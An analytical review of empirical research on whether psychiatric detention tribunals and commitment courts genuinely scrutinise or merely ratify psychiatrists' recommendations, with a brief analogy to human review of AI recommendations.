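# Do independent human reviewers merely ratify expert recommendations? Evidence from mental health tribunals and its meaning for AI oversight

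## How psychiatric detention is reviewed, and what would count as rubber-stamping

Involuntary psychiatric detention, or civil commitment, is the confinement of a person in hospital under mental health law without their agreement. It usually begins with a professional opinion and involves no criminal conviction, so most legal systems give someone outside the hospital the power to end it. Maylea (2026), in *Are mh consumers asked how they want legal services provided*, calls these outside reviewers civil commitment bodies and describes them as independent administrative or quasi-judicial entities, some tribunals and some courts, that decide whether doctors may assess, detain or treat a person against their will. There is a long-running dispute in mental health law over whether such bodies really test what psychiatrists tell them.

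### Who recommends detention, and on what grounds

The usual legal grounds for detention combine a mental disorder with a risk of harm, a need for treatment, or both. *Legislative differences in compulsory mental health care for children and adolescents* reports that European laws covering these age groups require a mental disorder in 88% of countries, danger to self or others in 71%, and a need for treatment in only 29%. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, a wider comparison, found that current risk is the main criterion in most of the systems it covered, including Germany and France. In Italy, by contrast, doctors need not show danger, but they must show that treatment is urgent, that the patient cannot or will not consent to it, and that no suitable alternative exists.

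In England and Wales, section 2 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* allows a hospital to detain a patient for assessment for up to 28 days if two doctors state in writing that the grounds are met. The grounds are that the patient has a mental disorder "of a nature or degree which warrants" detention and "ought to be so detained" for their own health or safety or to protect others. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will narrow these grounds by requiring doctors to show that serious harm may follow unless the patient is in hospital. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the provisions that took effect in February 2026, and the new grounds are not among them.

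The case for detention normally comes from the treating psychiatrist, the doctor in charge of the patient's care (in England, the "responsible clinician"). This doctor has watched the patient for days or months and knows the file better than anyone else at the hearing. *Working alliance, interpersonal trust and perceived coercion in mental health review hearings* points out that this doctor also has to justify continued detention in front of the patient, which sometimes harms their relationship. Some treating psychiatrists, however, recommend release at the hearing, and this affects the statistics considerably.

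### Courts and tribunals

Judges or specialist tribunals usually review psychiatric detention. In the United States, a judge decides at a commitment hearing whether to detain the patient. Judges also decide in much of continental Europe, within 24 hours in Germany and 48 in Italy. Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand use specialist tribunals. Jewell, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Predictors of Mental Health Review Tribunal (MHRT) outcome*, describe the typical panel in the United Kingdom as a judge, a medical member and a lay member, who together can uphold the detention or discharge the patient. Reformers hoped that this mix of expertise would lead to better decisions and that patients would participate more than they do in court.

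Tribunals differ in when they become involved and how cases reach them. In New South Wales, the treating team asks the panel to make an order. An English panel usually meets a patient who is already detained and decides whether detention should continue. English patients or their relatives generally have to apply for a hearing, though patients who have gone three years without one are referred automatically. Irish law sends detention orders to a tribunal automatically.

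When an English tribunal is unsure whether to keep a patient detained, the law now favours release, at least on paper. Section 72 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* requires the tribunal to discharge a patient if it is "not satisfied" that the grounds for detention still exist, and allows it to discharge in any other case. That requirement dates from November 2001, when the change described in Mental Health Law Online's *Mental Health Act 1983 (Remedial) Order 2001* took effect. Before then, an undecided panel could leave the patient in hospital.

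This process has the same structure as a human approving an AI system's recommendation. A recommender (the expert or AI system whose proposal is under review) holds most of the information and proposes a decision. A reviewer (the person or panel with power to accept or refuse it) has less time, often less expertise, and a good chance of being blamed if a refusal goes wrong. Mental health law has worked this way for decades and has left records that researchers can count. But the research on tribunals was not about AI, and the settings differ. A psychiatrist can be questioned and can lose a professional reputation, and the patient is often in the room to object. Any lesson for AI is therefore an inference that may not hold.

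### What separates scrutiny from agreement

A record of approval shows only that the reviewer agreed with the recommendation. A reviewer rubber-stamps a recommendation if they would have approved it whether or not it was sound. They scrutinize it if they test its grounds and would refuse it if those grounds failed. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer would have done if the same psychiatrist had proposed the same detention on bad grounds, and a transcript of one hearing cannot settle that.

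A panel's effort also doesn't show whether it is rubber-stamping. A conscientious panel may read every page and question everyone present, but if all its information comes from the doctor whose opinion it is reviewing, it has no way of finding a mistake and would approve the opinion whether or not it was right. By the definition above this is rubber-stamping, though the word is perhaps unkind to members who worked hard. Conversely, a judge who looks bored may have learned enough from twenty years of hearings to notice a poorly supported report.

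### Release rates, agreement and hearing time

Researchers can't observe the missing case, so they use what they can count. Their most common measure is the release rate, the share of decided cases in which the reviewer ends the detention. It tends to be low (9% of English hearings in 2013/14, according to the official figure quoted by Jewell and colleagues), and critics often take that as proof of rubber-stamping.

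A panel that releases a patient, however, may be agreeing with the psychiatrist. Jewell and colleagues followed patients from secure psychiatric wards in south London for two years. Seventy-nine of them had a tribunal hearing, and the panels released 28, or 35%. The psychiatrist's advice is on record for 27 of those releases, and in 18 the psychiatrist had recommended release. Psychiatrists recommended detention in 54 cases, and the panels released the patient in nine of them, or 17%. The panels also detained three patients whom the psychiatrist had recommended releasing. The overturn rate (the share of recommendations of any kind that the reviewer refuses or changes) was therefore 12 in 75, or 16%, less than half the release rate in the same hearings.

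A release may also not last. Macgregor, Brown and Stavert's synthesis of 32 empirical studies, *Are Mental Health Tribunals Operating in Accordance with International Human Rights Standards?*, cites an Irish survey in which 14% of consultant psychiatrists admitted to readmitting a patient after a tribunal had revoked the detention order.

In the London hearings, panels agreed with the psychiatrist in 84% of cases, and the odds of release were 30 times higher when the psychiatrist supported it. Deferential panels would produce figures like these, but so would independent panels that assessed the patients the same way the psychiatrists did. Jewell and colleagues built a statistical model that left out the psychiatrist's recommendation and used only the patient's leave status, recent aggression and scores on a violence risk assessment. It predicted 81% of outcomes correctly, close to the 84%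 agreement rate. This suggests that psychiatrists and panels were both responding to how ill and how violent the patient had been. But the treating team supplied much of that information. If panels learn about a patient's behaviour mainly from the people who want to detain the patient, responding to the facts is hard to distinguish from deferring to the psychiatrist.

Testimony offers a little evidence of whether tribunals rubber-stamp. Macgregor and colleagues found that medical evidence carried the most weight in tribunal decisions in many of the 32 studies they reviewed, and half of the informants in one Scottish study thought the outcome had been a foregone conclusion. Some Canadian informants, however, said that review boards did not accept psychiatric evidence without question. More than half of the studies scored below 15 out of 20 for methodological quality. Even a flawless interview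 study might not distinguish careful panels from careless ones, because patients who lose may well come away with the same impression of either.

Hearing time is the crudest of these indicators, but it limits what a hearing can achieve. According to the NSW Mental Health Review Tribunal's *What happens at civil hearings*, most hearings in New South Wales finish in about 30 minutes. In that time one or more health professionals give evidence, the patient responds, relatives may speak, and the panel asks its questions and decides, so nobody can cross-examine a psychiatrist at length. In an Australian study of 25 hearings that Macgregor and colleagues include, panels decided six on the paperwork alone. Very short hearings are a reason for suspicion, although they may follow hours of reading or concern a patient who does not contest the order. A long hearing is not much reason for confidence,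 because it may consist of a psychiatrist reading out a report.

### A worked example

A more serious problem with counting refusals is that even a careful reviewer will refuse few recommendations when most of them are sound. Suppose psychiatrists make 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a careful reviewer stops 80% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and mistakenly overturns 2% of the sound ones. The reviewer stops 40 wrong recommendations and overturns 19 of the 950 sound ones, which makes 59 refusals and an overturn rate of 5.9%.

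A reviewer who ignored the evidence and overturned 5.9% of cases at random would also refuse 59 recommendations, but only about three of those would be wrong. The other 56 would be sound, and 47 wrong recommendations would go through. Someone who saw only the overturn rates, or the agreement rates of 94.1%, could not tell the two reviewers apart.

If the careful reviewer works with better psychiatrists, who get only 10 of their 1,000 recommendations wrong, the reviewer stops eight errors and mistakenly overturns about 20 sound recommendations. The overturn rate is then about 2.8%, half what it was before, although the reviewer is just as vigilant. Most of the overturns are now mistakes because there are so few errors left to find.

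The last row of the table below adds a poor reviewer, who catches 20% of errors and overturns 1% of sound recommendations. The psychiatrists in that row are wrong about a quarter of the time.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Errors stopped | Sound recommendations overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |
| Random | 50 | 3 | 56 | 5.9% |
| Careful | 10 | 8 | 20 | 2.8% |
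| Poor | 258 | 52 | 7 | 5.9% |

In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer mistakenly overturns, then

overturn rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Official statistics give at best the overturn rate on the left-hand side of the equation, leaving three unknowns on the right. We can therefore infer very little about scrutiny from an overturn rate without outside evidence about *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. A low rate is strong evidence of poor scrutiny when errors are known to be common, but not otherwise. A reviewer cannot stop more errors than the number of recommendations it overturns, so if 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overturns 1%, it catches at most 20% of the errors.

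### Which cases reach the reviewer

Selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the cases reaching review differ from those settled earlier, can also make the overturn rate misleading. In the example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, the psychiatrists might look again because they know a hearing is coming, and withdraw 40 of the wrong ones. The careful reviewer then sees 960 cases containing ten errors, stops eight of those, and mistakenly overturns 19 sound recommendations, so the overturn rate falls to 2.8%. Withdrawal and review together have dealt with 48 of the 50 errors, up from 40 before, but the lower overturn rate makes the system look worse.

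Macgregor and colleagues found reports of psychiatrists revoking detention orders to avoid a tribunal, and regard this as an escape from accountability. It may be, but a doctor who releases a patient because the case for detention would fail at a hearing is also, in a sense, under review.

Selection can also raise the figures. Jewell and colleagues suspect that patients are more likely to apply when they know the clinical team supports their release, which would raise both the release rate and the rate of agreement without any panel disagreeing with a team. In their data, panels released 26 of 56 patients who were under special legal restrictions because of the risk they posed to the public, but only one of 20 who were not. A likely explanation is that treating teams can discharge unrestricted patients when they think them ready, so those who still need a hearing are mostly people the team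 wants to keep. For restricted patients, the tribunal is the main route to release, so panels see strong cases as well as weak ones. With only 20 unrestricted patients, the size of the gap is very uncertain, but it shows how much a release rate can depend on decisions made before the hearing.

### Why the error rate is hard to know

Most of these problems would shrink if we knew how many recommendations for detention are wrong. This is unusually hard to establish in psychiatry, first because "wrong" is hard to define. Whether a disorder "warrants" detention is partly a value judgement, so two competent doctors may disagree without either being mistaken. The threshold also varies between legal standards. *A comparison of mental health legislation from diverse Commonwealth jurisdictions* sets out international texts, including World Health Organization guidance that calls for a high probability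 of immediate or imminent harm or, for some severely ill patients, a likely serious deterioration. The Council of Europe's recommendations refer to a significant risk of serious harm, so a patient could meet their test but not the World Health Organization's.

An English tribunal has to decide whether the patient is "then suffering", on the day of the hearing, from a disorder that justifies detention. Patients improve under treatment, so a tribunal may release someone because they have recovered, and the recommendation that put them in hospital three weeks earlier may still have been sound.

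It is also hard to tell whether a detention was necessary, because no one can observe what the patient would have done if released. If a panel releases someone who goes on to hurt another person, the harm becomes widely known, but detaining someone harmless looks the same as detaining someone who would have been violent. Risk prediction doesn't solve this problem. Jewell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which established violence risk tools were good at identifying people at low risk but extremely poor at identifying those at high risk, the group the law is most concerned with.

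Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy get around this in *A Danger to Self and Others* by using the random assignment of physicians to people being evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation, as Psychiatry at the Margins explains in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*. Some physicians detain more readily than others, so chance decides whether a borderline patient goes to hospital. Comparing outcomes therefore shows how detention affected patients on whom physicians might disagree. On average, it harmed them. Detention raised the risk of a violent-crime charge in the three months after evaluation by 2.6 percentage points from a baseline of 3.3%, and the risk of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 point from a baseline of 1.1%, according to the *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* that accompanies the study.

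This suggests that many borderline detentions do more harm than good, but it does not give the value of *e* in the equation. The result is an average over disputed cases, so it cannot identify which detentions were mistaken, and it does not cover patients on whom physicians would agree. It also measures consequences, whereas a tribunal has to judge whether the evidence before it establishes the legal grounds for detention, and a detention can meet those grounds and still leave the patient worse off.

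## American commitment courts and the North Carolina study of 1975

For *Reformed Commitment Procedures*, Hiday (1977) sat through commitment hearings in one North Carolina county in the autumn of 1975 and tried to judge, from the same evidence as the court, whether detentions met the legal grounds. Two years earlier, the state had rewritten its commitment law to give patients a lawyer and a prompt hearing before a judge. Earlier researchers had found little real review in American commitment courts, and Hiday wanted to know whether judges had begun to decide cases themselves.

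### Hearings before the reforms

Hiday cites two 1960s studies of hearing length. Thomas Scheff reported an average of 1.6 minutes in a city court, and Fred Cohen reported 1.9 minutes in Texas. According to Time's *Courts*, Illinois judges worked so closely with medical advisers that they generally decided only whether a commitment involved bias or unethical conduct. One Chicago judge boasted that this was "the only court where the defendant always wins", reasoning that patients who went free were well and the rest were getting help.

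Hiday also gives an average of 4.7 minutes for Arizona. That figure comes from *The Civil Commitment Process* (1971), by Wexler, Scoville and colleagues, and covers only Maricopa County. The researchers once watched a judge there hear 18 cases in an afternoon. The patient's own lawyer, whom the court paid $10 a case, opened by asking the witnesses whether the petition for commitment was true. One psychiatrist gave a diagnosis and recommended commitment, and a second agreed. The judge then usually had the patient taken out without asking for a statement. No lawyer in these hearings asked a psychiatrist for anything beyond the recommendation, and one lawyer had himself sworn in as a witness against his client.

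In Arizona's Pima County, under the same state law, hearings averaged 27 minutes. They had been much like Maricopa's until September 1970, when the county began treating more people in the community and the court's load fell from 15 or 20 hearings a week to two or three. With more time, judges and public defenders started to question witnesses. Whether they reached different decisions is less clear. Wexler and colleagues print two Pima hearings at length, and the judge committed the patient in both. In one, the patient's mother, a home nurse, had offered to look after her.

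Judges followed the doctors in 97.9% of 396 Maricopa cases and 96.1% of 367 Pima cases. These figures may understate the agreement, because in many of the exceptions the doctor had recommended something the law did not allow. Hiday cites two other studies that found 100% agreement.

The Arizona files give a reason to doubt that the doctors were right nearly every time. In 45% of 342 medical reports, the account of the patient's dangerous conduct came from the petition, which was often written by a relative. In many cases only one of the two doctors had examined the patient, and that doctor briefed the other before the hearing. A judge who relied on two medical opinions might therefore have been relying on one examination and an unchecked allegation.

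Lawyers seemed an obvious remedy. Wenger and Fletcher reported in 1969 that patients with a lawyer had longer hearings and that judges committed them less often, even when an observer rated their mental condition as similar to that of patients without one. Hiday doubted that this would carry over to the reformed courts. The state had not supplied those lawyers, so the patients must have hired them, probably for the sole purpose of fighting commitment, and patients who could afford a lawyer had more money than the rest. A lawyer assigned by the court might see the job as checking the paperwork and helping the doctor's plan along. (A later study of state-funded lawyers in Israel tests this more directly.)

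Wenger and Fletcher's study is also one of the two that Hiday cites for 100% agreement between courts and medical reports. If both results are right, the lawyers cannot have persuaded judges to overrule doctors. Either the doctors recommended commitment less often when a patient had a lawyer, or the patients with lawyers differed in some way that the observer's rating did not capture.

### The new law and four signs of deference

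Under North Carolina's old law, two doctors could commit a patient by signing a certificate. The patient had no right to a lawyer, carried the burden of proof, and could reach a judge only by petitioning for habeas corpus, the traditional challenge to unlawful detention. The 1973 law allowed commitment only if a person was mentally ill or "inebriate" and imminently dangerous to themselves or others. A magistrate or court clerk, a local doctor, a hospital doctor and finally a judge each had to find that the person met these criteria, and any of them could end the case. The judge had to hold a hearing within ten days and needed "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence, the highest standard in civil law. A first commitment could last no more than 90 days.

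The law gave the patient a lawyer but provided none for the person seeking commitment, and in practice almost nobody argued that side. Judges complained to Hiday that they had to look for evidence themselves. The psychiatrist was usually absent and sent a standard form with a diagnosis and a recommendation instead. If neither the judge nor the patient's lawyer asked what the patient had done, the form might be most of the evidence the court had.

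Hiday observed 132 cases before three judges, about four-fifths of those the court heard between September and December. Three did not go to a hearing because two patients had run away and one had died. Judges dismissed another 59 with a brief statement because the psychiatrist had recommended release or the patient had accepted voluntary treatment. That left 70 hearings, six of which the patient did not contest, so lawyers argued 64. Hiday looked for four signs that judges were deferring to psychiatrists.

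| Sign of deference | What Hiday found | Her reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings shorter than 5 minutes | The 70 hearings averaged 18.5 minutes | Little deference |
| Judge and psychiatrist agree at least 80% of the time | Judges followed 42 of 56 recommendations to commit (75%) | Little deference |
| Commitment without adequate evidence of imminent danger | 27 of the 64 patients in argued cases | Some deference |
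| Neither judge nor lawyer asks about danger | 37.1% of hearings | Some deference |

The first two results are less reassuring than they look. Hiday admits that she chose the cut-offs by judgement, since earlier researchers had used none, and three more agreements would have put the judges over the 80% cut-off. Her average hearing time also leaves out the 59 dismissals. Including them at a minute each would lower the average to about ten and a half minutes, which is still far longer than anything Scheff or Cohen saw. Hearings that ended in release or outpatient treatment averaged 22.3 minutes and those that ended in commitment averaged 16.4, but this doesn't show that longer hearings make commitment less likely, because doubtful cases take longer to hear.

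The third measure is the most valuable because it does not depend on what the psychiatrist recommended. Hiday asked whether the evidence in court made imminent danger more likely than not. This was a lower bar than the law set, and she chose it to give judges the benefit of the doubt. She counted danger as imminent if it was likely to occur within about a week, judging by an act or threat on the day of the petition or during observation in hospital. Her results for the 64 argued cases are regrouped below.

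| Evidence of danger in court | Patients | Psychiatrist recommended commitment | Judge ordered commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | 17 | 15 (88%) | 16 (94%) |
| Remote | 21 | 18 (86%) | 15 (71%) |
| None | 26 | 23 (88%) | 12 (46%) |

Psychiatrists recommended commitment at almost the same rate whatever the evidence. Judges were half as likely to commit a patient when there was no evidence of danger as when there was evidence of imminent danger, so they cannot have approved every case. But they committed 12 people against whom Hiday heard no evidence of danger, and 15 more whose danger was too remote to satisfy the statute. The patients they committed included a man who had thrown one small rock five feet towards relatives standing fifteen feet away, and someone who had slept outdoors in a sleeping bag when it was 26°F.

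Of the 56 recommendations to commit, 41 lacked adequate evidence of imminent danger. Judges refused 14 of those, an estimated catch rate of 34%, and none of the 15 with adequate evidence. If remote danger also counts as a sufficient ground, 23 recommendations lacked support. Judges then caught 11 of them (48%) and mistakenly refused three of the 33 sound ones (9%). Overall, they refused a quarter of the recommendations to commit, which looks vigilant compared with the London panels' one in six, but they still accepted at least half of the unsupported ones.

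"Unsupported" here means unsupported by what people said in court. Hiday acknowledges that some of these patients may have been dangerous in ways that were never mentioned there. If they were, anyone studying review needs to know why the court didn't hear about it.

### When somebody asked about danger

In 37.1% of hearings, neither the judge nor the patient's lawyer raised danger or how soon it might occur. (This matches 26 of the 70 hearings, so it may include the six that patients did not contest.) Judges followed every recommendation to commit in these hearings, so all 14 refusals came from hearings where the judge or the lawyer had raised the subject. In those hearings, judges followed 56.8% of recommendations.

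Hiday's explanation is that a judge who hears no testimony about what the patient did has no basis for disagreeing with the psychiatrist, and so will always agree. When a witness has to describe the behaviour, the judge can compare it with the legal standard and may find that it falls short.

Questioning the evidence did not always help. In one case the petitioners were a man's brothers and sisters, who lived with their children in a house he owned, and his lawyer rebutted their allegations one by one. The "withdrawn" behaviour was listening to the World Series in his bedroom. He was "not eating" at home because he ate at work and in sandwich shops. His "violence" was a threat to make his relatives move out. The judge agreed that there was no evidence of danger but noted that the psychiatrist had reported that the man was schizophrenic and imminently dangerous. When the lawyer asked how the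 psychiatrist could know, the judge replied that psychiatrists had "tests and tricks not known to us".

The clearest instances of rubber-stamping in the study are the ten of 64 argued cases (15.6%) in which the judge said that the grounds for commitment had not been met but approved the recommendation anyway.

Judges and lawyers told Hiday that they deferred to doctors because they felt they lacked the expertise to disagree and wanted to get help for people who seemed to need it. Dislike of confrontation may also have played some part. In *Are lawyers enemies of psychiatrists?* (1983), Hiday surveyed 101 lawyers and judges who worked on commitment cases and found that they tended to think well of psychiatrists.

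### Did the questions cause the releases?

If questions caused judges to refuse weak recommendations, a court could improve its review simply by making sure that somebody always asked them. Hiday thought commitments would probably fall further if judges and lawyers pressed witnesses in every case. Monahan (1977), in *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment*, a commentary in the same journal issue, called that inference tenuous. Judges and lawyers had read the file before the hearing, and they might have both asked more questions and committed fewer people when the case in it was weak. The weakness of the file would then explain both the questions and the releases.

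Hiday had partly answered this objection by dividing the hearings according to her own view of the evidence. Where nobody asked about danger, judges committed everyone whom the psychiatrist recommended for commitment, however weak the evidence. Where somebody did ask, they committed 72.7% of patients if she thought the evidence showed imminent danger and 30% if she thought it did not. So even among the weak cases, judges committed fewer people when somebody asked about danger. But the size of the difference is uncertain because her percentages do not quite fit her counts. Judges committed 16 of the 17 patients with evidence of imminent danger, which makes a rate of 72.7% impossible. She was also judging the testimony, whereas Monahan was concerned with the written file.

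If nobody at a hearing asks about danger, little evidence of it will emerge, and an observer will mark the case as unsupported even if the patient had attacked someone the day before. In some of the 27 commitments without adequate evidence, the patient's lawyer may have known the facts were bad for the client and sensibly kept quiet.

Still, a strong file does not make questions unnecessary if the psychiatrist took its contents on trust. Hiday found that in most cases psychiatrists assumed the behaviour described in the petition had happened, even when the patient denied it and the court later found no evidence of it. Testimony often showed that petitioners had exaggerated. A judge who asked no questions because the file looked convincing could therefore have been relying on a petitioner's exaggeration that the psychiatrist had accepted as fact. Monahan's objection weakens the claim that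 questions caused the releases, but it does not show that the hearings without questions were adequate.

Monahan also pointed out that a single observer had judged the evidence, so the study could not show whether a second would have agreed. Hiday had not asked the judges what they meant by "imminent" either. If they looked two weeks ahead, or counted something the patient did the day before the petition, many of the 27 commitments might have met their standard. This criticism matters less for the 12 patients with no evidence of danger, and not at all for the ten cases in which the judge conceded the point, which Monahan found appalling.

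The setting also limits the result, because the study covered three judges in one largely urban county with a university medical centre and a state hospital within half an hour's drive. For *Judicial Decisions in Civil Commitment*, Hiday (1983) sampled cases across North Carolina in 1979. This time two observers independently recorded the testimony at each hearing, and she scored the evidence of danger from 0 to 9 according to how many kinds were present, such as a physical attack, a lethal weapon or a recent incident. In the 442 hearings she analysed, all for people alleged to be mentally ill, judges followed 61.8% of recommendations to commit.

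A recommendation to commit raised the probability of commitment by about 28 percentage points in her statistical model, and each additional kind of evidence raised it by about seven. Four kinds of evidence together had about the same effect as the psychiatrist's opinion, and evidence explained more of the variation in outcomes than the opinion did. The judges' attitudes to psychiatrists made no measurable difference. The model accounted for only 27% of the variation and did not include whether anyone had asked about danger. The results support one step of the earlier argument, that judges respond to evidence when they hear it, but do not show whether questions brought out that evidence.

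Hiday thought that judges had become more demanding since 1975 because the state's Court of Appeals was checking their work and they disliked being overruled. The court heard 25 commitment cases in the two years around her second study and consistently overturned commitments that lacked evidence of dangerous behaviour. According to a study she cites, Iowa's higher courts had heard no such appeals, and trial judges there ignored similar reforms. The comparison involves only two states, which differ in many other ways. The two North Carolina samples also differed, so the fall from 75% to 61.8% may not be a real trend.

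North Carolina may have been unusual. In *A Comparison of Commitment and Recommitment Hearings*, Parry, Turkheimer and Hundley (1992) reviewed the research since the reforms before presenting their own work on first and repeat hearings in Virginia. With few exceptions, including a paper by Hiday, earlier studies had found that courts rarely met the requirements of the new laws in practice. Lawyers tended to have little experience of mental health law and to be badly prepared for hearings.

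### Bargaining before the hearing

Patients' lawyers, not just psychiatrists, influenced some of the 59 cases that North Carolina judges dismissed without argument. A lawyer could subpoena the psychiatrist and, if the psychiatrist failed to appear, ask the court to reject the written report as hearsay. Lawyers subpoenaed ten psychiatrists in Hiday's sample, and only two came. Five lawyers told her that psychiatrists sometimes changed a recommendation from commitment to release after a lawyer subpoenaed them or threatened to.

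This is one side's account, and it is ambiguous. The psychiatrists may have been withdrawing weak recommendations, or they may have released people who met the legal grounds for commitment just to avoid spending a morning in court. Either way, the change appears in the records as agreement. If judges also followed the psychiatrist in the six uncontested hearings, as seems likely, they overturned the advice in 15 of 129 decided cases (12%). That figure excludes every recommendation that a lawyer had already reversed by telephone.

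Psychiatrists can also screen cases so strictly that a court finds few to refuse. *Process analysis of judges' commitment decisions* covers 35 patients who came before five Massachusetts judges, nearly all of whom were committed. It suggests this was because psychiatrists set too high a threshold for bringing a case. A near-total commitment rate, which looked like deference in Arizona, might therefore reflect doctors' caution.

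In California, hospitals often changed the grounds for detention before a judge heard the case. Warren (1977), in *Involuntary Commitment for Mental Disorder*, observed the hearings of 100 patients who had challenged their detention after an initial 72-hour hold. Claims that a patient was dangerous were often "bargained down" to grave disability before the hearing. Monahan reworked the figures and found that hospitals alleged danger to others in 62% of cases at the start and 28% three days later, while allegations of grave disability fell only from 78% to 74%. Hospitals were mostly dropping the claim of danger and keeping the claim of grave disability. Three days of medication may have made patients less dangerous, or hospitals may have dropped the allegation that would have been hardest to prove.

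In Chicago, bargaining usually kept the patient in hospital. Lewis, Goetz and colleagues (1984), in *The Negotiation of Involuntary Civil Commitment*, placed five observers with two public defenders at three mental health facilities in Cook County for five months in 1980. Hospital staff, prosecutors and often the patient's own lawyer preferred to avoid a hearing. To do so, they could persuade the patient to sign in as a "voluntary" patient, or postpone the case while the patient stayed in hospital and received treatment. At least 28% of those who signed in had at first resisted. One undecided woman signed as soon as staff told her it was time to go to court.

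The public defender who handled about three-quarters of these encounters saw his job as preventing involuntary commitments, which he did largely by preventing hearings. He once noticed that the hospital was holding a 17-year-old illegally because it had failed to renew the boy's voluntary papers. Telling the court would have forced the boy's release. The lawyer thought the boy needed more help, so he used the lapse as leverage to get the hospital and the prosecutor to accept another voluntary admission. When the boy refused to sign, the lawyer and the prosecutor agreed to postpone the case for 30 days, which kept him in hospital for as long as a voluntary admission would have.

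The other public defender fought for her clients' release and resisted postponements, but the same share of her cases, 5%, went to trial. Lewis and colleagues could not follow patients to the end, so they do not know whether her clients did better. They suspected that researchers were reporting lower commitment rates after the reforms partly because psychiatrists were now exercising their discretion in the hospital corridor instead of the courtroom. In the 159 encounters they saw that produced an outcome, judges ordered commitment in 21 and release in six. A researcher who counted only those 27 decisions would report a release rate of 22% and miss 116 other encounters in which the patient stayed in hospital, at least temporarily, without a judge deciding whether there were grounds for detention.

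## First and repeat commitment hearings in Virginia

Commitment orders expire, and a hospital that wants to keep the patient longer has to ask the court again. Researchers had mostly ignored these repeat hearings, although Parry and colleagues put them at about a third of the more than 500,000 commitment hearings in the United States each year. The little evidence they found was discouraging. In one unpublished Virginia study, judges committed 56.3% of patients at first hearings and 97.2% at repeat hearings. In another, repeat hearings lasted six to eight minutes, and 28 of 29 ended in commitment.

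Parry and colleagues compared first and repeat commitment hearings at Western State Hospital in Virginia. From June to August 1988, they observed every hearing there except those of patients whose main diagnosis was substance abuse, a total of 190 first hearings and 184 repeat hearings. The patients at repeat hearings had been in hospital for an average of 7.8 years in their current stay.

First and repeat hearings were governed by the same law and handled by the same group of people. The judge had to find that the patient was mentally ill, that the patient was dangerous or unable to care for themselves, and that no less restrictive alternative would do. Two "special justices", appointed by the local circuit court, decided all 374 cases. Each day, one of six lawyers represented every patient, and one of four outside clinicians (a psychiatrist, a general physician and two psychologists) examined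 them. Any difference between first and repeat hearings must therefore come from the patients or from how the participants treated the case.

### Less scrutiny the second time

| | First hearings | Repeat hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ordered involuntary commitment | 69.5% | 98.4% |
| Judge released the patient outright | 11.6% | 0.5% |
| Examiner recommended involuntary commitment | 70.0% | 98.9% |
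| Average length | 16.7 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Lawyer did not confer with the patient | 46.3% | 81.5% |
| Lawyer did not question the patient | 55.3% | 82.1% |
| Examiner did not question the patient | 1.6% | 18.5% |
| Judge did not question the patient | 54.7% | 56.0% |

The judges' questioning hardly changed between first and repeat hearings, mainly because they asked so little at either. They looked at the patient's file in only about a fifth of hearings of each kind. Lawyers and examiners, however, did less at repeat hearings. Examiners nearly always questioned the patient at a first hearing, but at almost one in five repeat hearings they asked the patient nothing. Instead, they more often questioned other witnesses, doing so in 54% of repeat hearings compared with 20% of first hearings.

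Those witnesses were probably hospital employees in many cases. Hospital staff brought the petition in 16% of first hearings and 94% of repeat hearings, and relatives attended only 4% of repeat hearings. State law also required a report from the local community services board, the public agency that screens patients before commitment. Boards supplied one for nearly all first hearings but for none of the 184 repeat hearings. At repeat hearings, the judge therefore heard almost entirely from the hospital seeking to keep the patient.

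Like Hiday in North Carolina, Parry and colleagues compared the legal grounds for each commitment with the evidence given in court. Judges relied on 343 grounds, sometimes more than one per patient, and for 139 of them (40.5%) nobody presented explicit evidence. Nearly all of those 139 were inability to care for oneself, which was the sole ground in 94% of repeat commitments. Evidence was missing for 31% of the grounds at first hearings and 48% at repeat hearings. The researchers report that this difference was not statistically significant, but a simple test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.002, well below the 0.01 they required, so the difference is probably real.

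The length of the orders also suggests that judges weren't tailoring their decisions to the patient. They could commit someone for any period up to 180 days, and they chose the full 180 in 92% of first commitments and 96% of repeat ones.

### Did judges follow the outside examiner?

At first hearings, hospital staff explicitly or implicitly recommended inpatient care for 160 of the 190 patients. The outside examiner recommended it for 144, and judges ordered it or let the patient accept it voluntarily for the same number. Judges must therefore have rejected the hospital's recommendation in at least 16 cases, apparently on the examiner's advice.

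The totals alone cannot prove that. Examiners recommended against inpatient care for 46 patients, and judges also ruled against it for 46. They agreed in every case if these were the same 46 people, but disagreed in 92 cases if there was no overlap. Full agreement is much closer to what the figures suggest, because the totals also nearly match for each type of outcome (examiners recommended releasing 25 patients and judges released 22), but the paper has no case-by-case comparison to settle it.

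The study's multivariate analysis doesn't show what influenced the judges' decisions either, because it compared first hearings with repeat hearings rather than patients who were committed with patients who were released. Parry and colleagues used discriminant analysis, a method that finds the combination of variables that best separates two groups. Sixteen variables correctly classified 81% of the hearings held back for testing. The variables that best distinguished first from repeat hearings included evidence that the patient was suicidal, the examiner's questions about treatment, the examiner's recommendation, and whether the lawyer had conferred with the client. The analysis confirms that both the patients and the quality of the review differed between first and repeat hearings.

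The totals for repeat hearings allow for less disagreement. Examiners recommended committing 182 of the 184 patients and judges committed 181, so the two must have agreed in at least 179 cases.

If judges followed the examiner throughout, only the examiner was testing the hospital's case at first hearings. Such judges would seem fairly independent of the hospital while the examiner was willing to disagree with it, and would seem to rubber-stamp its requests once the examiner stopped disagreeing. An institution can therefore stop scrutinizing requests even though the person with the power to refuse them behaves as before.

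### Routine or selection

Parry and colleagues suggest that lawyers and examiners came to see repeat hearings as a formality. The lawyers and examiners may have assumed that the hospital would already have discharged anyone fit to leave. They also had a financial reason to be quick, because the court paid them a flat fee for each case and a smaller one for repeat hearings. If routine is the explanation, scrutiny should fall at repeat hearings even when the patients are no more ill than those at first hearings. It should recover when someone takes part who doesn't treat these hearings as a formality or who is paid to be thorough.

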